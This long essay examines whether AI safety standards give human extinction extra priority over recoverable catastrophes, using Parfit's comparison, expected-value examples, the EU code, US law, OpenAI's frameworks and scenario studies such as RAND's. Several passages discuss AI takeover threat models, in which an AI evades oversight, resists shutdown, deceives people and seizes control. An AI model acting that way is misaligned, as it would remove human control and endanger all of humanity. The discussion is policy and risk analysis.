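# Human extinction versus recoverable catastrophe as a priority in AI safety standards

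## Two kinds of catastrophe and how a ranking becomes a priority

AI safety standards are the laws, codes of practice and company policies that set out which severe risks AI developers must look for and how much risk is too much. The people who write them can rank human extinction against a disaster that kills most people but leaves the rest able to rebuild, or they can leave the ranking undecided. Philosophers have argued about that ranking for decades, usually starting from the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where the British philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them.

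Hardly anyone disputes that peace is better than a war that kills 99% of people, or that such a war is better than one that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the bigger gap between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the gap between 99% dead and everyone dead was very much greater. He reasoned that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If humans don't destroy themselves, everything that has happened so far may turn out to be a tiny fraction of their history, and the survivors of the 99% war and their descendants could still live out nearly all of the rest.

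Parfit pointed out that two different groups could share this view. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would regret the happiness that extinction would prevent. Others care little about that sum but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would say the best of those still lies ahead. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad retells the comparison and collects further reasons from later writers, such as the projects that would remain forever unfinished and the end of every nation, culture and family.

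The case for the majority answer rests on counting deaths. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, the 99% war kills roughly 8.1 billion people, and killing everyone adds the remaining 82 million. Measured by deaths, the gap between peace and the 99% war is ninety-nine times as large as the gap between that war and one that kills everyone. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of the comparison to members of the public and mostly got the answer Parfit predicted. They think people focus on the immediate death and suffering and neglect the long-term consequences.

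Parfit's answer assumes that the survivors recover. *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*, a Times Higher Education profile of Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose doctorate Parfit supervised, includes this assumption when retelling the comparison, noting that humanity might eventually recover from the 99% war. If the 82 million survivors never rebuilt, both wars would wipe out most of the future Parfit cared about, and the gap between them would be far smaller.

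### Which disasters count as recoverable

*Extinction* means the death of all humans, with no successors. *Extinction of the human species* (Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the possible causes, including a scenario in which developers lose control of an AI system with superhuman planning ability, and the system then modifies the Earth's environment on a large scale without regard to whether humans can live in it.

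The words "no successors" matter here. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that if humans evolved into a new species, or if other beings with the same intelligence and sentience replaced them, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Greaves allows that those beings could be artificial, and counts only *premature* extinction as a catastrophe, because the heat death of the universe makes eventual extinction unavoidable.

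A *recoverable catastrophe* may kill most people, but humanity can later rebuild its population and civilisation. Nuclear war is the usual candidate. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team of modellers who estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, as smoke from burning cities dims the sun for years and harvests fail. Another team expects much less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with whatever came next.

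An *existential catastrophe* permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction does this, but so can events that leave many people alive. Ord's book *The precipice* (2020) also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a dystopia from which it never escapes. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave an example of each. Survivors on a ruined planet might live as foragers forever, or a totalitarian regime might take over the globe and hold everyone in a "world in chains". Permanent subjugation of this kind would be an existential catastrophe, though in principle the takeover itself might kill few people.

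*Global catastrophe* is the loosest of these terms. It covers any disaster of worldwide scale, recoverable or not, and authors set very different lower limits. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of 10% of the world's population, which today is more than 800 million people. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1–5% of everyone alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

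The line between a recoverable and an existential catastrophe is hard to draw because it depends on what happens afterwards. Greaves notes that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was permanent. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from a technology think tank, observes that even a collapse lasting millions of years would not count as existential if civilisation eventually recovered. Labelling a disaster with survivors as "recoverable" or "existential" therefore requires a forecast, often over a very long period.

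### The moral views behind the ranking

How much worse extinction is than a recoverable catastrophe depends heavily on *population ethics*, the study of how to value outcomes that differ in which people exist or how many. On the *total view*, an outcome is better if it contains more total well-being, so adding good lives improves it. Greaves and Ord observe that, other things being equal, this makes the continuation and expansion of humanity extremely important.

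On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT, 2024) argues that if adding happy people to the world is neutral, spending to reduce existential risk lacks one of its main supposed benefits. Even on this view, extinction would still be dreadful for the people it killed.

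*Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection from Oxford University Press, defines longtermism, broadly, as the view that making the far future go better is among the most important moral tasks people face today. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) defend a strong form of this view, that in many situations the most important feature of our actions is their impact on the long-run future.

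### From a ranking to a budget

Someone who accepts Parfit's ranking still can't decide what to do from the ranking alone, because governments and companies choose between measures that make one disaster or another slightly less likely, not between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone.

The most common way to compare such measures is by *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, give the example that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives can be a better bet than saving one life for certain, since it saves 100 lives on average. The same reasoning can make a very unlikely disaster a high priority if it is bad enough and somebody can do something about it.

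Two hypothetical safety programmes cost the same, in a world of 8.2 billion people. Programme A reduces the chance of a disaster that would kill 90% of people but from which the survivors would recover. Programme B reduces the chance of extinction, but by a smaller amount.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Kills 90%, survivors recover | Extinction |
| Deaths if it happens | 7.38 billion | 8.2 billion |
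| Cut in its probability | 0.1 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |
| Expected deaths averted | 7.38 million | 1.64 million |

A wins easily on a count of deaths. B wins only if extinction counts for more than the deaths it causes. Let W be the number of deaths that the decision-maker treats as equal to extinction. Programme B is then worth 0.0002 × W, which matches A's 7.38 million when W is 36.9 billion, or 4.5 times the death toll from extinction.

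Someone with a person-affecting view who counts only deaths has nothing to count toward the other 28.7 billion, and so picks A. On the total view, future lives can make up the difference. About 130 million babies are born each year, so it takes about 220 years to reach 28.7 billion births. If a life that never starts counts as much as a death, B begins to look better to anyone who expects humanity to last longer than that at its present size. This somewhat overstates the case for B, because a disaster that killed 90% of people would also prevent many births while the population recovered. If we count those births too, humanity has to last longer, perhaps by centuries, before B comes out ahead.

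Many people would put W far higher than 36.9 billion, the break-even point, at which extinction is five times as bad as the 90% disaster. Rendall, discussing Parfit's comparison, cites an estimate that the 100% war would be "something like a million times worse" than the 99% one. With a multiplier of that size, B would still beat A even if B were a hundred thousand times less effective than in the table. Some of Parfit's followers have drawn this sort of conclusion. *High risk, low reward* recounts that Ord and Nick Bostrom, another philosopher of existential risk, among others, treat reducing that risk as astronomically more valuable than work on problems such as poverty or global health.

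The example also assumes that the survivors in A recover. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that they never do, and that a permanent collapse would forfeit as much of the future as extinction. Programme A then protects the long-term future too, and B ranks above it only if extinction counts as more than about 65.6 billion deaths, eight times its real toll. If the chance of no recovery is one in five, B never ranks above A, however much weight the future gets, so even a committed longtermist would fund the programme against the 90% disaster.

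Still, W differs from the other numbers because it is a moral judgement. Researchers can try to estimate how likely a disaster is, how many people it would kill and whether the survivors would rebuild, even if their estimates are poor. No experiment will establish that extinction is equivalent to 36.9 billion deaths rather than 8.2 billion. Surveys can measure the weight people give to extinction, but people could be wrong, and Parfit thought most of them were. With the figures in the table, the choice between A and B depends on W.

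### Three separate claims

People who argue about AI risk tend to conflate three claims, even though evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The least demanding claim is that preventing catastrophes should take priority over many ordinary uses of the same money and attention. This claim requires no special view about extinction. Someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive can conclude from 7.38 million expected deaths averted, or even 1.64 million, that both programmes are well worth paying for.

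A second claim is that extinction deserves extra priority over recoverable catastrophes, beyond what its death toll would justify. This is Parfit's claim turned into policy, and it is where W applies. Readers can easily mistake other statements for this claim. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter which, as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could sign it believing that extinction is a million times worse than a pandemic, or that it is worse only by the difference in deaths.

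A further claim is that a given level of risk is acceptable. Suppose a rule lets a company release an AI system if the chance that it causes extinction is below one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, the rule permits up to 8,200 expected deaths per release, or 36,900 at the weight that makes B break even. Whether either figure is tolerable depends on what the system is good for, who benefits, and whether the people exposed to the risk had any say in it. Someone who gives extinction enormous extra weight could accept the rule because they expect the system to prevent other disasters, while someone who gives it no extra weight could still think that no company has the right to impose that risk.

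## What AI safety laws, codes and company rules say about extinction

People who write safety standards could act on Parfit's ranking by giving extinction its own category with stricter duties, setting a lower maximum probability for it than for other disasters, or reserving part of the testing budget for it. So far they have mostly not done so. The EU's code of practice for advanced AI, the state laws in California and New York, and OpenAI's main safety framework have no category for extinction. Congress defined extinction risk separately in 2022, but in a law about disaster planning, and it attached no special duty to the definition.

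### The 2023 statement

The *Statement on AI Risk*, a non-binding open letter, is the best-known text that puts extinction first. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, released it on 30 May 2023 as a single sentence for experts and public figures to sign. The statement calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

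Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed the AI extinction statement, and so did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many signatories came from outside the field, including Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

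The Center for AI Safety's short preamble explains why it wanted a statement, but not why the statement should be about extinction. The Center wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks, and that a public list would show how many experts shared that concern. In the press release, its director, Dan Hendrycks, compares the moment to the period before the atomic bomb and points out that the public wasn't thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. The Center also cites a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, and it asks for action on the harms AI already causes. Nobody in the release mentions future generations or argues that killing everyone would be much worse than killing nearly everyone.

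The comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war make it harder to read the sentence as endorsing Parfit's view that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. A pandemic or a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, so the signatories gave extinction from AI the same priority as disasters that are usually recoverable. Equal priority doesn't imply equal badness, so people who disagree about how much worse extinction is could all sign. The word "extinction" may appeal partly because people can agree that it would be terrible without agreeing on why.

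### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's code is much closer to a working standard. Companies can sign it voluntarily as a way of meeting some of their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The part on severe risks is the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting and expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, the makers of the most advanced models.

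Companies that sign must always consider four risks. One is that a model helps cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. Another is loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The others are large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, in which a model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

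The chapter never uses the words "extinction" or "existential". The European Commission expects companies to write scenarios for each risk, and a company could write one in which loss of control or an engineered pandemic ends in human extinction, but nothing requires it to. The drafters' definition of loss of control could cover a single model that its developer can't switch off for a weekend, and they took no position on whether people would ever regain control.

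Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. Such a risk has to be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The drafters then list six "contributing characteristics":

- the risk grows with a model's capabilities
- it grows with the model's reach
- it can strike faster than people can respond
- it can set off other risks
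- it is difficult or impossible to reverse
- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm

The item about reversal comes closest to Parfit's distinction, but it covers both changes that nobody can ever repair and changes that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair. Extinction would qualify, and so would a disaster that set civilisation back by two centuries. The European Commission doesn't ask companies to treat one as worse than the other, or to give this item more weight than the other five.

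Once a company has identified a risk, it has a lot of freedom in how it assesses it. It must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it can express the estimate as a word such as "critical", a box in a grid or a range of damage in euros. It then writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. For the four named risks, these must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must also build in a safety margin and justify its conclusion to the EU's AI Office. If the risk isn't acceptable by the company's own criteria, the company may not go ahead until it is.

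The European Commission's chapter sets no value for W, the number of deaths that a decision-maker in the two-programme example treats as equal to extinction. One company could start its top severity class at a thousand deaths and treat everything in that class alike. Another could add a class for threats to humanity's survival and demand far stronger evidence of safety before releasing a model that might belong in it. Both could presumably comply with the chapter if they justified their choices well enough. Each company therefore decides how much worse extinction is than other disasters and how much risk of either it will accept.

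### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

U.S. law distinguishes human extinction from other global catastrophes, which the EU drafters did not do. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (6 U.S.C. § 821). It defines global catastrophic risk separately, as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. Under these definitions, a permanent global dictatorship counts only as a global catastrophic risk because people would survive it, although Ord would call it an existential catastrophe.

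Congress also wrote a joint definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats", but removed the reference to extinction before enacting it. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), as introduced in June 2022, included threats that could "lead to human extinction". The enacted definition refers to the failure or destruction of critical infrastructure and to significant harm to civilisation. This probably changes little in practice, since anything that killed everyone would also do significant harm to civilisation, but the edit is odd given that Congress wanted extinction to stand out. Both versions give the same examples, including pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies, and AI would count as an emerging technology.

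The Act's first practical requirement is a report to Congress, due within a year and then every ten years. Under section 823 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security must collect expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. The Secretary must also list possible threats, including very unlikely ones. This makes the list more likely to cover extinction, because many of the events that might kill everyone are very unlikely. But Congress gave no instructions for comparing consequences, so officials have no mandate to treat extinction as worse than its death toll alone would imply. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, carried out an assessment under the Act.

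The Act's other main requirement is a plan to meet the American public's basic needs, such as food, water, shelter and health services, after a catastrophe. The U.S. Code requires officials to assume that much of the infrastructure is down, that state and local governments can barely function and that the military can't do much to help. Such a plan could matter a great deal after a disaster that killed most people, and might even help determine whether humanity recovered, but it would be useless after extinction. Judging by the preparations the Act orders, Congress cared more about recoverable catastrophes than about extinction.

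### Minimum levels of harm, and what lies above them

State laws and company frameworks usually set a minimum amount of harm for a risk to count as catastrophic or severe. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets this threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The framework, published in May, describes how the company's practices fit legal requirements such as the California law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). None of these definitions has a second, higher threshold, so the same label covers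 a disaster with 50 deaths and extinction, which would kill 164 million times as many people.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a higher threshold, defining "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The company says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". On a plain reading, a disaster that kills a thousand times as many people deserves a thousand times as much attention, and extinction deserves attention in proportion to 8.2 billion deaths. Anyone who wanted to give extinction more attention than that would have to argue that its magnitude includes the loss of future lives.

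Above the floor, OpenAI sorts capabilities into two tiers. A model reaches the High tier if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical tier if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. For Critical models the company lists these capabilities and harms:

| Area | What a Critical model can do | Harm that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the making of a biological threat without a person | Millions of deaths, with few safeguards available to society |
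| Cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Catastrophe from attacks on military or industrial systems, or on OpenAI itself |
| AI self-improvement | Fully automate AI research | New risks that appear faster than oversight can handle, including risks to human control |

In all three rows, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. The tiers depend more on how new a threat is than on how many people it could kill. A model that helped a novice make a known pathogen would belong in the High tier, even if the pathogen could kill a great many people. The largest death toll OpenAI names for these tiers is in the millions, far below that of a disaster that kills most people, let alone everyone.

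OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the top tier, Critical, for cybersecurity. It based that decision on Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI did not need to estimate how many people might die or whether anyone would survive.

Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company still classified Astra under the existing tiers. OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes its practices at each stage of a model's life. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment once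 the public has access.

### Whether extra weight gets in without being stated

A critic could accept all this and still suspect that these standards were written to give extinction extra weight. A standard could do that without using the word "extinction", by choosing hazards that matter mostly because of extinction, penalising irreversible harm, or directing testing towards the problems that worry longtermists most.

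If someone who counted only the deaths of people now alive would have made the same choices, those choices are poor evidence of extra weight on extinction, whatever the drafters believed.

**The choice of hazards** gives the critic some evidence. Loss of control has no historical death toll comparable to that of pandemics or war, yet the EU drafters made it one of only four risks that companies must always consider. About half of the 14 model capabilities that the European Commission lists as possible sources of risk relate to it, including evading human oversight, self-replication and automating AI research. The drafters also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, which favours speculative hazards like this one.

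Someone who counted only present deaths could also want loss of control on the list, since even a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone means 8.2 million expected deaths. Harmful manipulation has the same status as loss of control. The drafters explain that risk by its effects on democratic processes and fundamental rights, and someone selecting hazards mainly for their power to end humanity would probably not have included it. The European Commission also tells companies to draw on wider examples that are even less related to extinction, including privacy, discrimination, non-human welfare and child sexual abuse material.

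OpenAI's choices are stronger evidence against the critic. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, it can be measured, and the danger is new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. Such requirements tend to lower the priority of speculative extinction scenarios. In the 2025 framework, a model's ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown on its own is only a "research category", for which OpenAI is still working out the threat. Help with nuclear weapons is another research category. Someone who thought extinction a million times worse than other disasters would probably not have waited for better measurements before giving autonomous replication the closest attention.

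Rules on irreversible harm look like a more promising way to give extinction extra weight, since nothing is less reversible. A standard could do this by counting permanent harms far more heavily than temporary ones, even if it wasn't based on Parfit's argument. The EU chapter doesn't weight permanent harms this heavily. It uses reversibility to help companies decide whether something is a systemic risk, and a disaster that would take centuries to repair qualifies as easily as one that could never be repaired.

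OpenAI has a similar test with a different meaning. For its most closely tracked capabilities, the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", which OpenAI explains as harm that people feel at once or that has no feasible remedy. An attack that killed 3,000 people in an afternoon would meet this test even if the rest of the world recovered within months. The test is about whether anyone could step in before the damage is done, and a company has good reason to consider that for small disasters as well as large ones.

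The EU chapter ranks harms most clearly in its deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a person's death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The European Commission probably wanted early warning of failures that could spread, because a power grid that has just collapsed may endanger many more people within days. A critic might instead see a preference for keeping civilisation running over saving individual lives, but if the deadlines measured moral importance, a cyberattack that hurt nobody would matter more than a death.

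**Testing effort** could in principle reveal a company's value of W, regardless of its published rules. Suppose a company believes that one hazard has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people, and another has a one in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. The expected deaths are 100,000 and 82,000. If the company spends ten times as much on testing for the extinction hazard, and a dollar reduces either risk by the same proportion, then it is treating extinction as equal to 100 billion deaths, about twelve times the number of people who would die.

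Doing that calculation for a real company would require its probability estimates and its spending on each hazard. OpenAI's publications suggest where it directs its effort but don't reveal how much effort it makes. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. Someone worried about extinction would want outside scrutiny of these areas, but so would someone worried about hacking, and OpenAI had new reasons to worry about hacking. Constantin connects the rewriting of the framework to the breach at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and to Astra's approach to the Critical cyber threshold. The company's new monitoring came with a compute overhead of about 20%, which a company could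 accept after a breach without caring about future generations.

In one case, OpenAI does explain its ranking of hazards, saying that it prioritizes biological evaluations over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe. Counting only deaths among people alive today would lead to the same ranking.

The EU chapter doesn't give extinction extra weight in testing either. It suggests at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for evaluating most systemic risks, with no longer period for loss of control. However, it also tells companies to make their scrutiny proportionate to each risk, and each company estimates severity for itself. Extra weight for extinction could most easily enter through those estimates. Managers could define severity classes that treat extinction as a million times worse than a catastrophe that killed 99% of people, or classes that give it no extra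 weight. Either way, the classes would then shape the company's testing, safety margins and release decisions.

The AI Office would see the company's full justification, except for any redactions that national security laws require. The public might see much less, because the European Commission asks companies to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. A company could therefore make a moral judgement about extinction on behalf of everyone its models put at risk, and most of those people could not find out what it was.

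## Scenario studies of whether an AI catastrophe would be recoverable

A company that ranks its hazards by severity needs to know both how many people each disaster would kill and what would happen afterward. As W grows, hazards that might permanently end humanity's future rank higher relative to those whose survivors would certainly rebuild. Two people with the same moral views can therefore disagree about which AI risks to test for first because they have different beliefs about whether anyone would survive and what the survivors could do.

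Headline estimates of AI risk don't settle whether a catastrophe would be recoverable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who estimate the probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Scenario studies are more useful because they describe how a disaster might unfold and check the steps against physical, biological or historical limits.

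### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND published the best-known study of this kind, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, in May 2025. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, explains that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then tried to disprove this by finding such a scenario. They didn't count the collapse of society or the death of almost everyone as extinction. They asked only whether an AI could kill all humans, not whether it would want to.

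The team examined three threats that people often regard as existential. They found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer expects that even if an AI launched every warhead, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would leave survivors who could eventually restore the human population.

The researchers were less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. To cause extinction, an AI would have to reach those communities too. The researchers could not tell whether this was likely, but they could not rule it out.

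Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer doubts that ordinary carbon dioxide emissions could kill everyone, but much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as calling this "a true extinction threat", though they were unsure what AI would contribute.

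In all three cases, they concluded that extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and a way to keep running without them. The last requirement is a serious obstacle today because power stations and data centres depend on human workers. An AI that killed most people early on might cause its own shutdown before it could kill the rest.

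Vermeer's article is mostly reassuring in tone, but its results are less reassuring. One working scenario is enough to refute the hypothesis, whereas a failed nuclear scenario is evidence only about nuclear weapons. The team found one scenario that failed, one it couldn't rule out and one that potentially refuted the hypothesis. These results are decent evidence that killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone, but weak evidence that AI couldn't kill everyone. Vermeer himself says the idea that it could isn't absurd.

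### Objections to the RAND study

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on extinction risk, gave the most direct reply in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that the RAND researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that they were trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than they are.

The objection seems right that a study of three methods can't put an upper limit on the risk from methods nobody has thought of. The RAND team also acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine several methods, which makes its findings on each one less reassuring. But if the possibility of unknown methods were enough to dismiss every negative finding, no scenario study could ever lower anyone's estimate, and the objection would give no reason to prefer 10% to 0.1%. When a commenter asked the Observatory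 for a concrete counterexample, it didn't supply a new physical method. Most of RAND's four requirements would also apply to a method nobody has invented yet. For example, an AI that depends on human electricians would need a way to keep running after their deaths, whatever weapon it used.

The Observatory's other main objection is that an AI doesn't need to kill everyone to take over. This objection is stronger, and I think it is decisive against any broad reading of the study.

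Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The same proportion of today's world population would be roughly a million deaths. Once in control, an AI could cause human extinction at any time and by any means it chose.

The Rotterdam figure leaves out the soldiers and civilians who died elsewhere in the invasion, but it's still true that conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they conquer. The example is much weaker evidence that a takeover would last. The occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years because powerful countries outside it were still fighting, and a worldwide takeover would leave no such countries. Another commenter complained that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. That's a fair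 defence of the study, but it also means the study isn't a reason to dismiss loss of control.

RAND's conclusion that extinction requires an actor who seeks it is also much less convincing once an AI has taken over. The researchers thought that geoengineering on the necessary scale had to be deliberate partly because the AI would have to hide it from human observers. An AI that already ran the world would not need to hide it, and could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of some other project, which is the scenario of indifference that ÓhÉigeartaigh describes.

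### Whether survivors could rebuild

Even if a disaster leaves survivors, they may later die out. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) assumes that civilisation has collapsed and estimates the chance that humanity dies out within about a generation.

| Initial deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
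|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

These verdicts are compatible with enormous further loss of life. In the mildest case, where the disaster initially kills half of humanity, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects only several tens of millions of people to survive indefinitely once the stored food ran out. The total death toll could then reach about 99% of humanity, and the disaster could still be recoverable.

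She is optimistic for three reasons. Survivors could live on leftover supplies while they learned to farm or fish. Between one and two billion people already practise subsistence farming, so many survivors would already know how. And survivors would live in scattered groups, so a drought or epidemic that killed one group would usually not reach the others.

Scattering survivors across many groups can greatly reduce the chance that all of them die out. If 8 million survivors were split into 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, it's 45%, though Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that a group that large would be so likely to fail.

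Treating each group's survival as independent is a reasonable approximation for droughts but not for a hostile AI, which might hunt down every group. Even a 1% chance of that would raise the 1 in 3,000 estimate to slightly more than 1 in 100. Rodriguez studied what happens after a catastrophe ends, whereas a hostile AI might still be running and trying to kill people. Her results therefore apply best to AI disasters in which the system fails along with the power grid or in which humans were the attackers.

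Rodriguez and Vermeer also disagree about very small populations. Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Rodriguez puts the genetic minimum even lower, at 100 to 1,000 people, but she thinks a few thousand survivors would probably fail to repopulate the Earth, because small groups would struggle to grow food and withstand bad luck. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

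Survival is only part of recovery, since people could live as farmers indefinitely without rebuilding industry. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez's best guess is that regaining today's technology would take at most a couple of thousand years. Survivors would know that advanced technology was possible and would have machines to take apart and copy. She also estimates that a population reduced by 90% could return to its old size in about 100 years at the fastest growth rate ever recorded, or about 240 years at a slower one.

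The 240-year figure looks optimistic. A Happier World, a video series that summarises a chapter of MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*, says Europe took two centuries to regain its population after the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans. At that pace, tenfold growth would take more than 600 years. But even a 2,000-year recovery would be very short compared with the billion years Parfit had in mind, so it would still preserve nearly all of the future.

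A slow recovery leaves more time for another disaster to strike. The RAND researchers warned that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, and that the risk of extinction could be high even with a viable number of survivors. Rodriguez replies, in effect, that hunter-gatherers lasted for somewhere between 100,000 and a million years. If natural disasters would wipe out such a population once every 100,000 years on average, then 2,000 years of vulnerability adds about a 2% chance of extinction. The risk could be higher for a few scattered bands on a damaged planet.

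Fuel might be a bigger obstacle. In a video, A Happier World says it expects survivors of a disaster that killed 99% of people to reindustrialise, but they would probably need coal at first, and easily accessible coal is disappearing. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, commented on the video's script that extinction after a collapse and a collapse with no recovery are both unlikely, but nobody can rule them out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's.

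Recovery might also bring back the original danger. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that "recovery" has no standard definition and proposes that a civilisation has recovered when it regains the technology to cause its own collapse. A society that recovered in this sense after an AI disaster might soon have to decide whether to build advanced AI again.

All of this rests on very little evidence. According to A Happier World, no collapse in history has killed more than 20% of the world's population. Hiroshima got its trains running within days and regained its population within a decade, but it had help from the rest of Japan. On the pessimistic side, Rodriguez describes European explorers who starved for lack of local knowledge in places where local people lived comfortably. She spent 5 to 10 hours on her section about surviving without modern food, water and power systems, drawing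 on popular books, newspaper opinion pieces and expert interviews. Wiblin and Harris say she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. Her rough ordering of the cases seems sound, but a standard shouldn't treat the difference between a 1% and a 5% chance of no recovery as measured.

### Takeovers that leave people alive

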